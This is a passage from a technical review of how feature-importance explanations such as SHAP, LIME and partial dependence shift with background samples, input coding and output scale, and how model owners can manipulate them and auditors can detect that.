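In each dataset, they tracked the curves of the inputs with the highest, median and lowest importance at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles. They kept the network fixed and altered two other important inputs in the evaluation rows. One method added random noise with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.25. The other used a genetic algorithm that, over 200 rounds, kept and recombined the altered datasets that pushed the curve closest to 0 or 1. The algorithm added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.33 and replaced any value that fell outside the input's normal range.

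The paper plots the gap between the effects of noise and search but gives no summary figures for it. The search drastically changed the curve in most cases on the diabetes data but changed it little on the synthetic data. On average, partial dependence moved less than the alternative that averages only over rows where the input is already close to v.

Neither alteration closely resembles the shifts an analyst usually meets. The search may have missed worse datasets and so understated the worst case. A move to a new region or year can change averages and correlations in many inputs together, unlike independent noise in two columns.

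To test changed models, they added three datasets, on income, credit and heart disease. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the networks' weights, one layer after another from the output backwards, and repeated this 20 times. Partial dependence changed, but in many cases ALE changed much less, even when the noise had clearly reduced the model's accuracy. They count this as a failure because an explanation should change when the model is badly damaged. The damaged networks are not equally accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about how explanations vary among good models. It does show that an unchanged ALE curve is poor evidence that a model has stayed the same.

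### More rows from the same population

A curve can also be wrong because it comes from too few rows. In the same-sign example, partial dependence at x₁ = 1 has a standard error of √(0.25/n) on the first sample, which is 0.05 for 100 rows and 0.005 for 10,000. More rows from the first population bring the estimate closer to 0.5, but they don't correct for a shift to the other population, where the value is 0.75.

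Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separate this sampling error from errors in the model. The sampling variance is proportional to 1/n for partial dependence and roughly to K/n for ALE with K intervals, because each interval holds only a fraction of the rows. Centring the curves removes this variance for any input that the model does not combine with others.

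In simulations with 1,250 rows, Heiß and colleagues either used all the rows both to train the model and to draw the curve, or trained on 80% and drew the curve from the other 20%. For a tuned boosted-tree model and an input with an interaction, the total variance of the partial dependence curve was 0.022 with the training rows and 0.028 with the held-out rows. For accumulated local effects (ALE), it was 0.034 and 0.094. Reusing the training rows added no noticeable bias, so the larger sample was usually the better choice for these curves. This does not apply to permutation importance, which is calculated from the model's errors, because those errors can be misleadingly small on the training rows. Heiß and colleagues leave shifts between populations to future work.

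### The background sample in a SHAP score

Global SHAP importance depends on two sets of rows: the ones the analyst explains, and the background sample. A linear model f = Σ βⱼxⱼ makes the role of each one visible. The SHAP value of input j is its coefficient βⱼ times its distance from the background mean μⱼ, so

global importance of j = |βⱼ| · average of |xⱼ − μⱼ| over the explained rows.

Suppose an insurer charges a fixed fee plus £20 for each year of a car's age and £150 for each past claim. It explains the premiums of four drivers whose cars are 2, 4, 6 and 8 years old. Two of the drivers have made one claim each.

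| Background sample | Importance of car age | Importance of claims |
|---|---|---|
| The same four drivers | £40 | £75 |
| Owners of new cars, half of them with one claim | £100 | £75 |

Claims matter more when the insurer compares the drivers with each other, and car age matters more when the insurer compares them with owners of new cars. The formula and all four premiums are the same in both rows.

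Importance scores also depend on which rows are explained. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (Barmandah, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reports SHAP values for a model that predicts a patient's weekly dose of the blood thinner warfarin. In one dataset of 1,780 patients, genetic inputs received 64% of the total importance, and the gene VKORC1 was the strongest predictor. These figures are averages over the patients explained. If a hospital explained only patients who share one version of the gene, and used the same patients as the background, the gene's score would be zero, even though the model would still use it.

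### How large the background has to be

Analysts often use a small background sample because the computation is slow. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one run that explained predictions for 9,000 borrowers using 100 background rows took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU.

The linear formula suggests that small backgrounds distort global scores much less than single explanations. Suppose an input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of 100 background rows typically differs from the true mean by about 0.1, which shifts every SHAP value for the input by 0.1 times the input's coefficient. Some values grow in magnitude and others shrink, so the changes nearly cancel in the global score, which rises by only about 0.5%.

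Some studies do find stable global scores. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), on a type of low-carbon cement, compared backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows over ten splits of the data, and the scores and rankings barely changed. *φ-Table* (2025) varied the number of explained rows instead and found that rankings from as few as 50 rows were close to those from up to 600.

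An older study of a hospital model was less reassuring. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), Yuan, Liu and colleagues trained one neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and drew 100 random background datasets of each size. They split each global ranking into quarters and compared the quarters between runs, using the same overlap measure as Arslan and colleagues. The average overlap was 0.87 with 100 background rows and 0.92 with 1,000, but the exact order was much less repeatable. At 100 rows, the second quarter was the least stable, with an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the top quarter and 0.95 for the bottom one.

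Rankings for single predictions vary far more. Hwang and colleagues kept each model fixed and explained the same cases with five different backgrounds. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three inputs differed in 49% of comparisons with 100 background rows, and still in 19% with 1,600. With 100 rows, the top input differed in 43% of comparisons, but in only 4% and 6% on two smaller datasets, about credit and diabetes. The SHAP values moved little, so many of these changes were probably swaps between inputs with nearly equal values. Hwang and colleagues also caution that other random steps in the software may account for some of the variation.

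Importance rankings are less stable when the background sample is very small. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* reports that with 30 patients in the background, the rank correlation between runs of a breast-cancer model averaged 0.59, and two top-ten lists shared fewer than half of their inputs.

### Choosing the rows

A more representative sample can partly make up for having fewer rows. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) choose rows whose joint distribution closely matches that of the full data, instead of drawing them at random. On five datasets, this cut the error of SHAP values and of a related global score by roughly 20% to 45% for the same number of rows. The method helps less with rankings. In the credit example, Hwang and colleagues found that the top input changed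 in 32% of comparisons with this method, down from 43%.

Another common shortcut replaces the data with the centres of 100 clusters. The results hardly vary between runs, but they can differ consistently from those the full data would give, so repeatability alone is a poor basis for choosing the background data. For a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three features differed from those found with the full training data in 89% of comparisons using cluster centres, but in only 6% using random samples of 100 rows.

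Sampling error can be judged against the score with the full background, but there is no equivalent correct answer for the choice of population. *RelShap* (2026) argues that it makes little difference whether the background comes from the training rows or the whole dataset, as long as the two have the same distribution. When the distributions differ, the analyst has to decide which comparison the reader needs, and can pick rows that produce a desired answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers dependence on the baseline a failure only if the analyst does not say which baseline they used, or presents the result as the only correct one. By that standard, the insurer can report that car age has an importance of £100 only if it says that the comparison is with owners of new cars.

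## Age and race recoded: the same classifier with different explanations

SHAP values also depend on how an analyst codes each input. Age can be an exact number or a range, and race can have four categories or two. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used 2018 census survey data from Virginia to test how much such ordinary choices affect the values.

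One task used eight inputs to predict which of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The other used 16 inputs to predict which of 25,524 people had public health insurance. Both classifiers were boosted trees trained with XGBoost. Some experiments used a new model for each coding. Others used one model trained on the original data and recoded only the rows given to SHAP. Only the experiments with a fixed model show that one classifier can have several explanations.

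### How a group makes an unusual age look typical

The paper illustrates the idea with four loan applicants. As a numerical example, suppose a lender scores applicants by giving one point for every ten years of age and two points for a master's degree.

| Applicant | Age | Education | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | Bachelor's | 3 |
| Bob | 40 | Bachelor's | 4 |
| Cat | 50 | High school | 5 |
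| Dan | 40 | Master's | 6 |

With all four people as the background sample, age contributes 4 points on average and education 0.5. Ann gets 3 points for age and none for education, so her SHAP values are −1 for age and −0.5 for education, which makes age the most important feature.

Now the analyst sorts the ages into "under 50" and "50 and over", and replaces each age with the median of its group. Ann's age becomes 40 and the average age rises to 42.5. Her SHAP value for age is now 4 − 4.25 = −0.25, while education stays at −0.5 and now ranks first. Her age value moves closer to zero because an age of 30 is unusual among these applicants, whereas three of the four are under 50. *VARSHAP* (2025) traces such effects to SHAP's use of background values from the whole dataset.

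Hwang and colleagues found the same effect for one person in the income data. They kept the model fixed, divided age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median age in its range. The SHAP value of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first place to fifth. Another passage in the paper gives the original value as −0.59, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Both explanations pointed to the same decision. In a case from the insurance data, an age of 22 lost nearly all its importance once ages were grouped into ranges.

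Grouping can also change the prediction. Ann and Bob have identical rows after grouping, so a fixed model that receives those rows must give them the same prediction. If the lender approves scores of at least 3.5, it refuses Ann at her real age and approves her at the grouped one. The paper's illustration still shows Ann refused and Bob approved, which is possible only if the model still receives their exact ages.

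### Shifts over the whole dataset

For the income data as a whole, Hwang and colleagues varied the number of age groups and trained a new model each time. With more groups, age became more important on average and ranked first for more people. For some people, its rank moved by as many as 20 positions. Such a large move is possible with only eight inputs because the ranking counts each category of a categorical input separately. Where age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five positions.

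These shifts reflect both a new coding and a new model. A model trained on coarse age groups has less information about age and may use it less, in which case a lower score is correct. Recoding can also affect accuracy. In *Impact of Feature Encoding on Malware Classification Explainability* (2023), a classifier was 99.2% accurate when each category was coded as a number and 98.5% accurate when each category had its own column.

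### Merging race categories

For race, Hwang and colleagues also kept the model fixed. Their formal description has the model trained on recoded data, which contradicts their account of the set-up. The original coding had one column for each of four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other). They added up the SHAP values of these columns to get one value for race, then merged categories in five ways. The table shows the share of people for whom the SHAP values no longer added up to the model's original decision.

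| Race groups after merging | Income | Public insurance |
|---|---|---|
| White; everyone else | 1.44% | 0.43% |
| White and Black; Asian and Other | 1.90% | 2.00% |
| White and Asian; Black and Other | 0.84% | 0.35% |
| White; Black; Asian and Other | 0.28% | 0.33% |
| White; Asian; Black and Other | 0.35% | 0.26% |

Putting White and Black people in one group greatly reduced the importance of race in both tasks, nearly to zero in the insurance task. Yet the decision changed for at most 2% of people, or about 500 in the insurance data. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal to the model and that merging the groups weakens that signal.

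Merging racial groups in the data could lower the global importance of race without any change to the model. Suppose 70% of applicants are White, 20% are Black and 10% belong to other groups, and a model adds one point for White applicants only. The SHAP value of race is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for White applicants and −0.7 for everyone else, so its global importance is 0.42. Now suppose White and Black applicants are merged into one group. The model has no column for that group, so it has to be entered under an existing one. If it is entered as White, 90% of rows get the point. The SHAP value becomes 0.1 for White and Black applicants and −0.9 for the rest, and global importance falls to 0.18. The model still adds no point for applicants entered as Black, but the explanations for Black applicants now show race as a small advantage.

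*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves that adding up the Shapley values of a category's columns generally doesn't give the Shapley value of the original category, because splitting one input into several changes the number of players in the game. In the paper's simulation, the coding changed the values of the other inputs and even the sign of a category's value. The remedy is to reveal all the columns of a category together, as a single player.

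### SHAP and LIME on the same people

A shift in a SHAP value means little if rerunning the software would change the value by as much. In a 2026 follow-up, Hwang and colleagues found that on larger datasets, including the Virginia income data, redrawing the background sample changed explanations more than retraining the model did. The 2025 study did not compare its shifts with this kind of noise.

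*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) makes that comparison and adds a second method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME creates thousands of random variations of a row and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the predictions, giving more weight to variations close to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

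Patel trained a random forest on 32,561 rows of 1994 US census data to predict incomes above $50,000, then kept the model fixed and changed only the age column. Patel divided ages into three, five or ten groups, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its group. Patel then used SHAP and LIME to explain the model's predictions for the same 120 people under every coding. LIME's software sorts numerical inputs into four groups by default, so Patel turned this off to prevent it from grouping the exact ages.

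To measure noise, Patel explained the classifier's predictions for people at their exact ages several times, using different random seeds. The last two columns below show the typical change in the score for age divided by the typical difference between these repeats.

| Age groups | Predicted classes changed | SHAP change ÷ noise | LIME change ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 59.4 | 3.23 |
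| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 1.7% | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 3.3% | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.8% | 2.4 | 0.10 |

The predicted class changed for between one and seven of the 120 people. The forest's ranking accuracy, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, fell from 0.9138 to 0.9097 at worst. Yet for 45% to 94% of people, the predicted class stayed the same while the SHAP value of age moved further than it did in 95% of the repeats.

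The order of the inputs barely changed. The top three were typically the same under every coding, although age moved by at least one place for 80% of people when SHAP was used with the widest age groups. In Hwang and colleagues' example, age fell further, from first place to fifth, but that example concerns one chosen person. Their ranking also gave each category its own place, so age could fall behind more entries than in Patel's ranking of 12 inputs.

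LIME and SHAP do differ in two ways, at least for this forest and these settings. LIME is noisier, with 2.5 to 4.6 times as much spread between repeats. SHAP is more sensitive to grouping. Age's share of the explanation changed 3 to 14 times as much with SHAP as with LIME, and the difference was statistically significant under all six codings.

Patel's results do not establish that LIME is more robust than SHAP. SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus the average, so any change in the prediction must change them. LIME's coefficients are slopes, so they can stay the same while the constant in its formula changes instead. LIME also fits a straight line across the steps that grouping creates, which may smooth them away. Patel's design cannot distinguish these explanations from the possibility that LIME's noise hides a real effect.

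The LIME ratios below 1 need similar care because Patel compared exact and grouped ages using the same random draws but measured noise using different ones. A ratio of 0.06 therefore means the effect is small compared with LIME's noise, not that there is no effect. For the same reason, we shouldn't read much into the finding that grouping changed LIME's rankings less than a rerun did.

### When the shifts survive averaging

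Most of these results concern single predictions, and some of the shifts cancel out in a global score. Goldwasser and Hooker note that analysts average the absolute values of LIME scores, as they do with SHAP scores.

Among the four loan applicants, grouping cut the size of Ann's SHAP value for age from 1 to 0.25 and Cat's from 1 to 0.75, but raised Bob's and Dan's from 0 to 0.25. The global importance of age fell only from 0.5 to 0.375. The global importance of education was 0.75 before and after grouping, so the global ranking stayed the same even though Ann's top input changed.

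In a linear model, the global importance of age is its coefficient times the average distance of people's ages from the mean μ. Suppose the analyst replaces each age with the mean of its group. If everyone in a group is older than μ, or everyone is younger, the individual shifts cancel and the group's average distance from μ stays the same. The importance of age can fall only if some group contains people on both sides of μ.

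Take people spread evenly over the ages 20 to 69, and a model that adds one point per year:

| Coding of age | Global importance |
|---|---|
| Exact | 12.5 |
| Five ten-year groups | 12.0 |
| Under 45; 45 and over | 12.5 |
| Under 60; 60 and over | 8.0 |

With ten-year age groups, the SHAP value of a 49-year-old falls from 4.5 to 0 and that of a 29-year-old grows in size from 15.5 to 20, yet the global score changes by only 4%. Splitting ages into two groups at 45 leaves the global score unchanged, while splitting them at 60 lowers it by 36%. If medians or midpoints are used instead of group means, the increases and decreases cancel only approximately.

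The score also depends on how the SHAP values are averaged. *CIMLA* (2023) squares the values, averages them and takes the square root. On that measure, the cut at 45 lowers the score from 14.4 to 12.5, because grouping ages always removes the variation within each group. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) averages the values with their signs, so a positive value for one person can cancel a negative value for another, even when both are large.

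Shifts in individual importance values still show up in the global average when grouping moves most of them in the same direction. Suppose an insurer charges drivers under 25 an extra £300, and they make up 10% of its customers. The global importance of age is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × £300 = £54. If an analyst groups everyone under 40 and enters their age as 32, the fixed model never applies the surcharge and the score falls to zero. The race mergers are another example, since Hwang and colleagues' results for them are already averages over everyone.

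### Log-odds or probabilities

An analyst can also change the feature ranking without changing the inputs, by explaining the model's output on a different scale. Many classifiers calculate log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert them to a probability p. Log-odds of 0, 1 and 7 correspond to probabilities of 50%, 73% and 99.9%. The conversion changes neither the decisions nor the order of the applicants, so accuracy stays the same.

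In a hypothetical model of loan defaults, the log-odds of default are 1 for low-income applicants and −1 for high-income applicants, with half the applicants in each group. A recent bankruptcy adds 8 to the log-odds, and one in ten applicants in each income group has had one.

| Scale | Global importance of income | Global importance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Probability | 0.21 | 0.09 |

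Bankruptcy ranks first when importance is measured in log-odds, and income ranks first when it is measured in probabilities. A bankruptcy changes an applicant's log-odds a lot, but the probability cannot rise above 100%. Income changes the probability moderately for the 90% of applicants without a bankruptcy.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million cases from a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed inputs. In one setting, the first input was 5 times as important as the second in log-odds and 6.41 times as important in probabilities. When both inputs' effects were a hundredth as large, the ratio was 5 on both scales, because converting log-odds to probabilities is almost linear over a short range. The same input ranked first on both scales in all these global comparisons. For single predictions, the top input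 differed between the scales in 3.5% of cases when one input had twice the effect of the other.

The global order can also change in practice. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) converted one model's explanation from log-odds to probabilities and found that its important inputs changed order.

An analyst may switch scales without noticing. According to SHAP's documentation, its tree explainer defaults to log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers but to probabilities for scikit-learn random forests. Reports on two models can therefore differ partly because of a default setting. Some researchers guard against this by naming the scale. For example, *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* specifies log-odds.

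Even when working in log-odds, an analyst can either average the log-odds directly or average the probabilities and convert the result to log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of an unknown input that makes the log-odds either 0 or 4 with equal chance. The average log-odds are 2. The corresponding probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%, or log-odds of 1.05. Ordinary SHAP values of a log-odds output are based on the average log-odds. An analyst who wants to know how an applicant's risk of default changes as more is learned about them needs to average the probabilities first.

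Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the lender uses, which is the probability if the lender estimates default rates and the yes-or-no decision if it only accepts or rejects applications.

### Whether a recoded input asks a different question

One reply to all of this is that a recoded input poses a different question, so a different answer is no error. Patel proves a version of this for SHAP. Let q be the function that replaces an age with its group's midpoint, and B the background sample. Then

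SHAP(f with q applied first, x, B) = SHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

This holds because SHAP builds its rows by combining values from x with values from B, and the rows are the same whether the ages are changed before or after that step. The grouped explanation therefore correctly explains the same model, but for a slightly different person compared with a slightly different population. With three groups of equal width, everyone under 41 is assigned an age of 29.2.

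Amoukou and colleagues show that Shapley values stay the same when a recoding keeps all the information in an input, as when ages in years become ages in months, and the model's formula changes to match. If the values change after such a recoding, the change would need another explanation, such as retraining or an input split into several columns. Grouping an input's values discards information, so it can legitimately change the Shapley values.

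We think the reply is right about the calculation, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused them. Ann's grouped explanation adds up to a score of 4, but the lender gave her a 3. Hwang and colleagues' check compares only the decisions, so it would miss this difference whenever both scores fall on the same side of the cutoff. Ann needs the explanation for age 30 if the lender's model receives exact ages, and the grouped explanation if it receives age groups. In the second case, an explanation based on her exact age would describe a model the lender doesn't use.

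## Deliberate manipulation: what was shown and how it can be checked

Anyone who chooses the coding, the comparison rows or the model can deliberately make a sensitive input look unimportant. Such choices can also be innocent, since an analyst who groups ages before running SHAP may only want a tidier chart. Five studies published between 2019 and 2024 showed how much deliberate choices can change an explanation while accuracy hardly changes.

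### The demonstrations and what later work found

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered the heat maps that show which parts of a photo an image classifier relies on. In almost every setting, this worked for more than half of 10,000 test photos, while accuracy fell by about 2%. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, hid a model's use of a sensitive input from many popular importance methods with little change in accuracy. Slack and colleagues (2020), using data on COMPAS, local crime rates and German credit, kept SHAP and LIME from ranking race or gender first in explanations of classifiers that relied on them, while the decisions stayed nearly identical. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, cut the sensitive input's score without changing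 the models or their accuracy. The median cut was about 90% on two datasets and about 50% on two others. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, used car insurance and COMPAS data and made partial dependence curves for age, race and car value nearly flat while keeping almost all of the original predictions.

Most of these studies concern explanations of single predictions. Laberge and colleagues' score covers a whole dataset, but it isn't the average absolute SHAP value. It compares each person x in one group with each person z in another and averages the signed SHAP values:

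Φⱼ = average of φⱼ(x, z) over all pairs

These scores add up to the difference between the two groups' average predictions. If sex accounts for 5 points of an 8-point gap in hiring scores, cutting its contribution by 90% leaves 0.5 points. The gap stays about the same, so roughly 4.5 points move to other inputs, such as height.

Later work has mostly confirmed the results. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated Slack and colleagues' COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) ran ten tests on similarly altered models. In nine of them, SHAP and LIME ranked the sensitive input first in at most 5% of explanations. Hwang and colleagues presented their recodings of age and race partly to warn that a vendor could use them to lower a protected input's SHAP rank. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence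 (AI)* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that such deception remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, as long as the reviewer relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

### What a low score can prove

The demonstrations show that a model can use an input even when that input has a low score. This can also happen without any dishonesty, as the flat partial dependence curve of f = x₁x₂ showed.

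None of the five studies measured how often owners falsify scores. Each group of researchers altered its own model or sample, so their success rates don't show what share of published reports are false.

A low score is still evidence that a model doesn't use an input, but the strength of that evidence depends on who produced the score. Suppose half of all models use a sensitive input. Honest scoring would produce a low score for 10% of the models that use it and 95% of those that don't. If 2% of the owners whose models use the input falsify the score to make it low, a model with a low score has an 11% chance of using the input. If half of them do, the chance is 37%.

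All five demonstrations assume an owner who wants to deceive and who controls the model or the data. This assumption is far-fetched for a developer debugging their own model, but much less so for a company under review, which normally has that control. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a bank that refuses a loan has an incentive to give an explanation the applicant cannot contest.

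There is also some evidence, though not about importance scores, that companies adapt to tests they can anticipate. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators ran in its public advertising library and deleted the scam advertisements those searches would find.

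How easily scores can be manipulated also depends on the model and the measure. Heo and colleagues' least successful alteration worked on 27% of photos for DenseNet121, but on 83% and 88% for the other two networks. Alterations aimed at one heat-map method also worked on a second method for between 0% and 92% of photos, so comparing methods only sometimes reveals the change. In Chauhan and colleagues' replication, LIME withstood weak alterations that affected SHAP, but failed abruptly against stronger ones.

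Xin and colleagues found that making partial dependence curves flatter generally meant keeping fewer of the model's original predictions. Strong correlation between inputs leaves more room for manipulation, because more of the constructed rows fall outside the data. But weak correlation does not rule it out, since their method also worked in a simulation with six inputs where every pair had a correlation of only 0.3.

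### Who draws the sample

In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, the reviewer sees the model's predictions for everyone in the dataset, but the company chooses the few hundred rows for which it discloses the other inputs. The reviewer then runs statistical tests to check whether the predictions in those rows look like a random draw. The tests raised false alarms on no more than 5% of samples that really were random, but they consistently missed the manipulation.

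A reviewer can avoid this problem by choosing the rows at random. The company numbers every row, the reviewer draws the numbers, and the company discloses those rows. This reveals no more data than before. The company has to fix the list before the draw, and the reviewer has to be able to confirm that it is complete, such as by comparing it with decisions sent to customers. Laberge and colleagues show that scores from random samples have approximately normal errors, so the reviewer can report a confidence interval.

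Random sampling does not protect against an altered model. In Xin and colleagues' scenario, a reviewer could examine the whole dataset and would find nothing wrong with it.

### Testing the deployed model

A reviewer also needs to know that the model under review is the one customers face. They can send realistic cases through the ordinary customer channel and compare the answers with those of the review copy. If the two models disagree on a share m of such cases, k random cases reveal at least one disagreement with probability

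1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

If two models disagree on 1% of cases (m = 1%), checking 299 randomly chosen cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement. Agreement on all of them rules out a crude swap of one model for another, but not a model that behaves oddly only on unrealistic rows, because ordinary customers never submit such rows.

Paired cases are more informative. The reviewer submits two realistic applications that differ only in the sensitive input and compares the answers. Rawal and colleagues describe such a test on a language model that screens résumés. Changing only the names and political views had a negligible effect in that test.

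The reviewer should look at the spread of the differences as well as their average, because a penalty for some applicants can cancel a bonus for others. Paired cases also do not detect a feature's influence when the model uses another feature in its place. If a lender's model uses postcode as a substitute for race, changing only the race column will have no effect.

### Comparing outcomes by group

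Comparing outcomes directly does reveal the effect of stand-ins, and it requires no importance scores. The reviewer computes the share of each group that receives the favourable decision and checks whether the gap exceeds a limit.

Owners can also game this test if they know which cases the reviewer will use. Godinot and colleagues calculate that an owner has to change only two answers to hide an excess gap of one percentage point among 400 people in two equal groups. Their defence hides the reviewer's choice of cases from the owner. The two sides agree on a long list of cases, and the owner computes an answer for each. The reviewer then retrieves some of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that returns entries from a database without revealing which ones. Retrieving an answer took about a millisecond for a small database and under four seconds for an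 eight-gigabyte one.

The reviewer also includes k cases whose true answers they already know, for example from ordinary use of the service. If the owner has changed m of n answers, the probability that at least one known case exposes this is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where q is the chance that the owner fails to recognise a known case. The table shows the results for 50 known cases and an owner who wants to hide half of the gap.

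| Data and groups | True gap (points) | Smaller group's share | Detection, sample known to owner | Detection, sample hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 34% | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, sex | 14.8 | 19% | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card default, sex | 2.8 | 40% | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit card default, marital status | 0.9 | 46% | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, language | 0.8 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

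Godinot and colleagues calculated these percentages from the formula, not from live audits. If the owner knows the sample, the share of answers it must change equals the amount to hide times the smaller group's share. For race in COMPAS, that is 0.082 × 0.34 = 2.8%. Detection is therefore weak if either number is small. If the sample is hidden from the owner, a 95% chance of detection requires 66 known cases for race in COMPAS, but more than 5,000 for the Twitter data.

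How much hiding the sample improves detection also depends on how cautious the owner is. An owner who wants to pass four times out of five needs a safety margin against an unlucky draw. By the paper's formula, this margin is larger than the permitted gap in all seven settings tested, so in the calculation the owner removes the whole gap instead of half. An owner who accepts roughly even odds of passing would not change a larger share of answers than before, and detection would not improve.

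*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) instead has the reviewer decide in advance which models someone could reasonably expect for the task, then check whether the answers are consistent with any of them. According to Godinot and colleagues, this works only while the owner doesn't know exactly what the reviewer expects.

None of these tests shows why a gap exists. Laberge and colleagues give the example of a job that involves carrying heavy objects. A model that selects on strength and one that selects on sex may produce similar gaps, although the employer could defend only the first. To tell them apart, a reviewer still has to find out which features the model uses.

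### Scores based on realistic rows

Conditional measures depend little on how a model behaves on impossible rows, so they leave much less room for the kind of manipulation Xin and colleagues used. Laberge and colleagues did not test conditional Shapley values, so it is still unclear how well those values resist manipulation when the owner chooses the sample.

A low conditional permutation score does not prove that a model ignores a sensitive input, because an input with a near copy scores close to zero even if the model depends on it. If a sensitive input has a high conditional Shapley value, paired tests can help show whether the model relies on the input itself or on proxies for it.

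Rawal and colleagues avoid constructed rows altogether. Their method fits one formula to predictions that the system has already made:

C(x) ≈ F( G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) )

Here C(x) is the system's prediction, G is a constant, and F converts the total to a probability if the system is a classifier. The sum includes only the known inputs. During fitting, the method randomly leaves out inputs so that the formula gives a reasonable estimate from any subset. The importance of input j for a given case is fⱼ(xⱼ), which is how much knowing its value should change a guess about the prediction.

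In all ten tests on altered models, this method ranked the sensitive input first in more than 89% of explanations, and in six of the tests the figure was 100%. That is a large improvement on SHAP and LIME, but the alterations targeted those two methods, not the new one, and the recorded predictions were genuine. A reviewer who lets the owner pick the records still has the same sampling problem as before.

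The method also measures something different, because an input can predict a model's output without influencing it. With the two identical sensors, suppose the model uses only X₂ and the fitting process includes each input half the time, independently. The best coefficient w for both sensors then minimises 1 − 2w + 1.5w², which gives w = 2/3, so the unused sensor gets the same score as the used one.

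A score of zero also does not prove that an input is unused. In the same-sign model, if each input is positive half the time, independently of the other, knowing one input does not help predict the output. Both inputs then score zero, although together they determine every prediction.

The approach has a clear advantage when a reviewer has records but can't query the system. Reviewers in that position usually train a model to imitate the system and explain the imitation instead. Rawal and colleagues trained several imitations of Amazon's product rankings, with accuracies between 69% and 72%, and found that SHAP and LIME results varied significantly with the choice of imitation. Their own method, which needs no imitation, identified "sold by Amazon" as an important input that the explanations of the imitations had missed.

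Chauhan and colleagues tried a simpler defence, which multiplies each input's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 against weak and moderate alterations, then declined gradually as the alterations grew stronger. They did not test alterations designed to fool the combined score, or how well that score explains ordinary models. Multiplication also has a weakness. If either method gives the sensitive input a score of zero, the product is zero, so completely fooling one method is enough to hide that input. A reviewer looking for hidden reliance would do better to investigate any input that ranks high under either method.

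### Models that a reviewer can read

If the model is simple enough to read, the reviewer can check its formula directly. Xin and colleagues note that in an additive model, which sums one curve per input, the partial dependence curve for an input matches the model's own curve for it, apart from a constant. For these models, a partial dependence curve that is flat over all the values of an input proves that the model ignores that input over that range.

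The manipulation in Laberge and colleagues' study also fails on additive models when the sensitive input has two values. Suppose the model adds h(0) to its output for one group and h(1) for the other. The SHAP value of the sensitive input is then h(0) − h(1) for every pair of people from different groups, so no choice of rows can change the average. The owner can move the score only if the sensitive input's effect on the output depends on other inputs.

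These guarantees apply on the scale where the model is additive, which is log-odds for a logistic regression, and they don't cover stand-ins. The reviewer still has to confirm that the published formula is the one in use, and many owners will refuse to publish it.

### Proof that an explanation came from the committed model

Cryptography can commit a model's owner to one set of weights while keeping them secret. In ExpProof, the owner publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each prediction, the customer receives a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that the explanation follows from the committed weights. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. The owner and the customer each supply a random number, and these numbers together determine which variations of the case LIME tries, so the owner can't pick convenient ones.

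Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets about income and credit. For neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. Proofs for a variant of LIME that first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision took almost five minutes each. Rounding the networks' weights to suit the cryptography lowered accuracy by about 1%.

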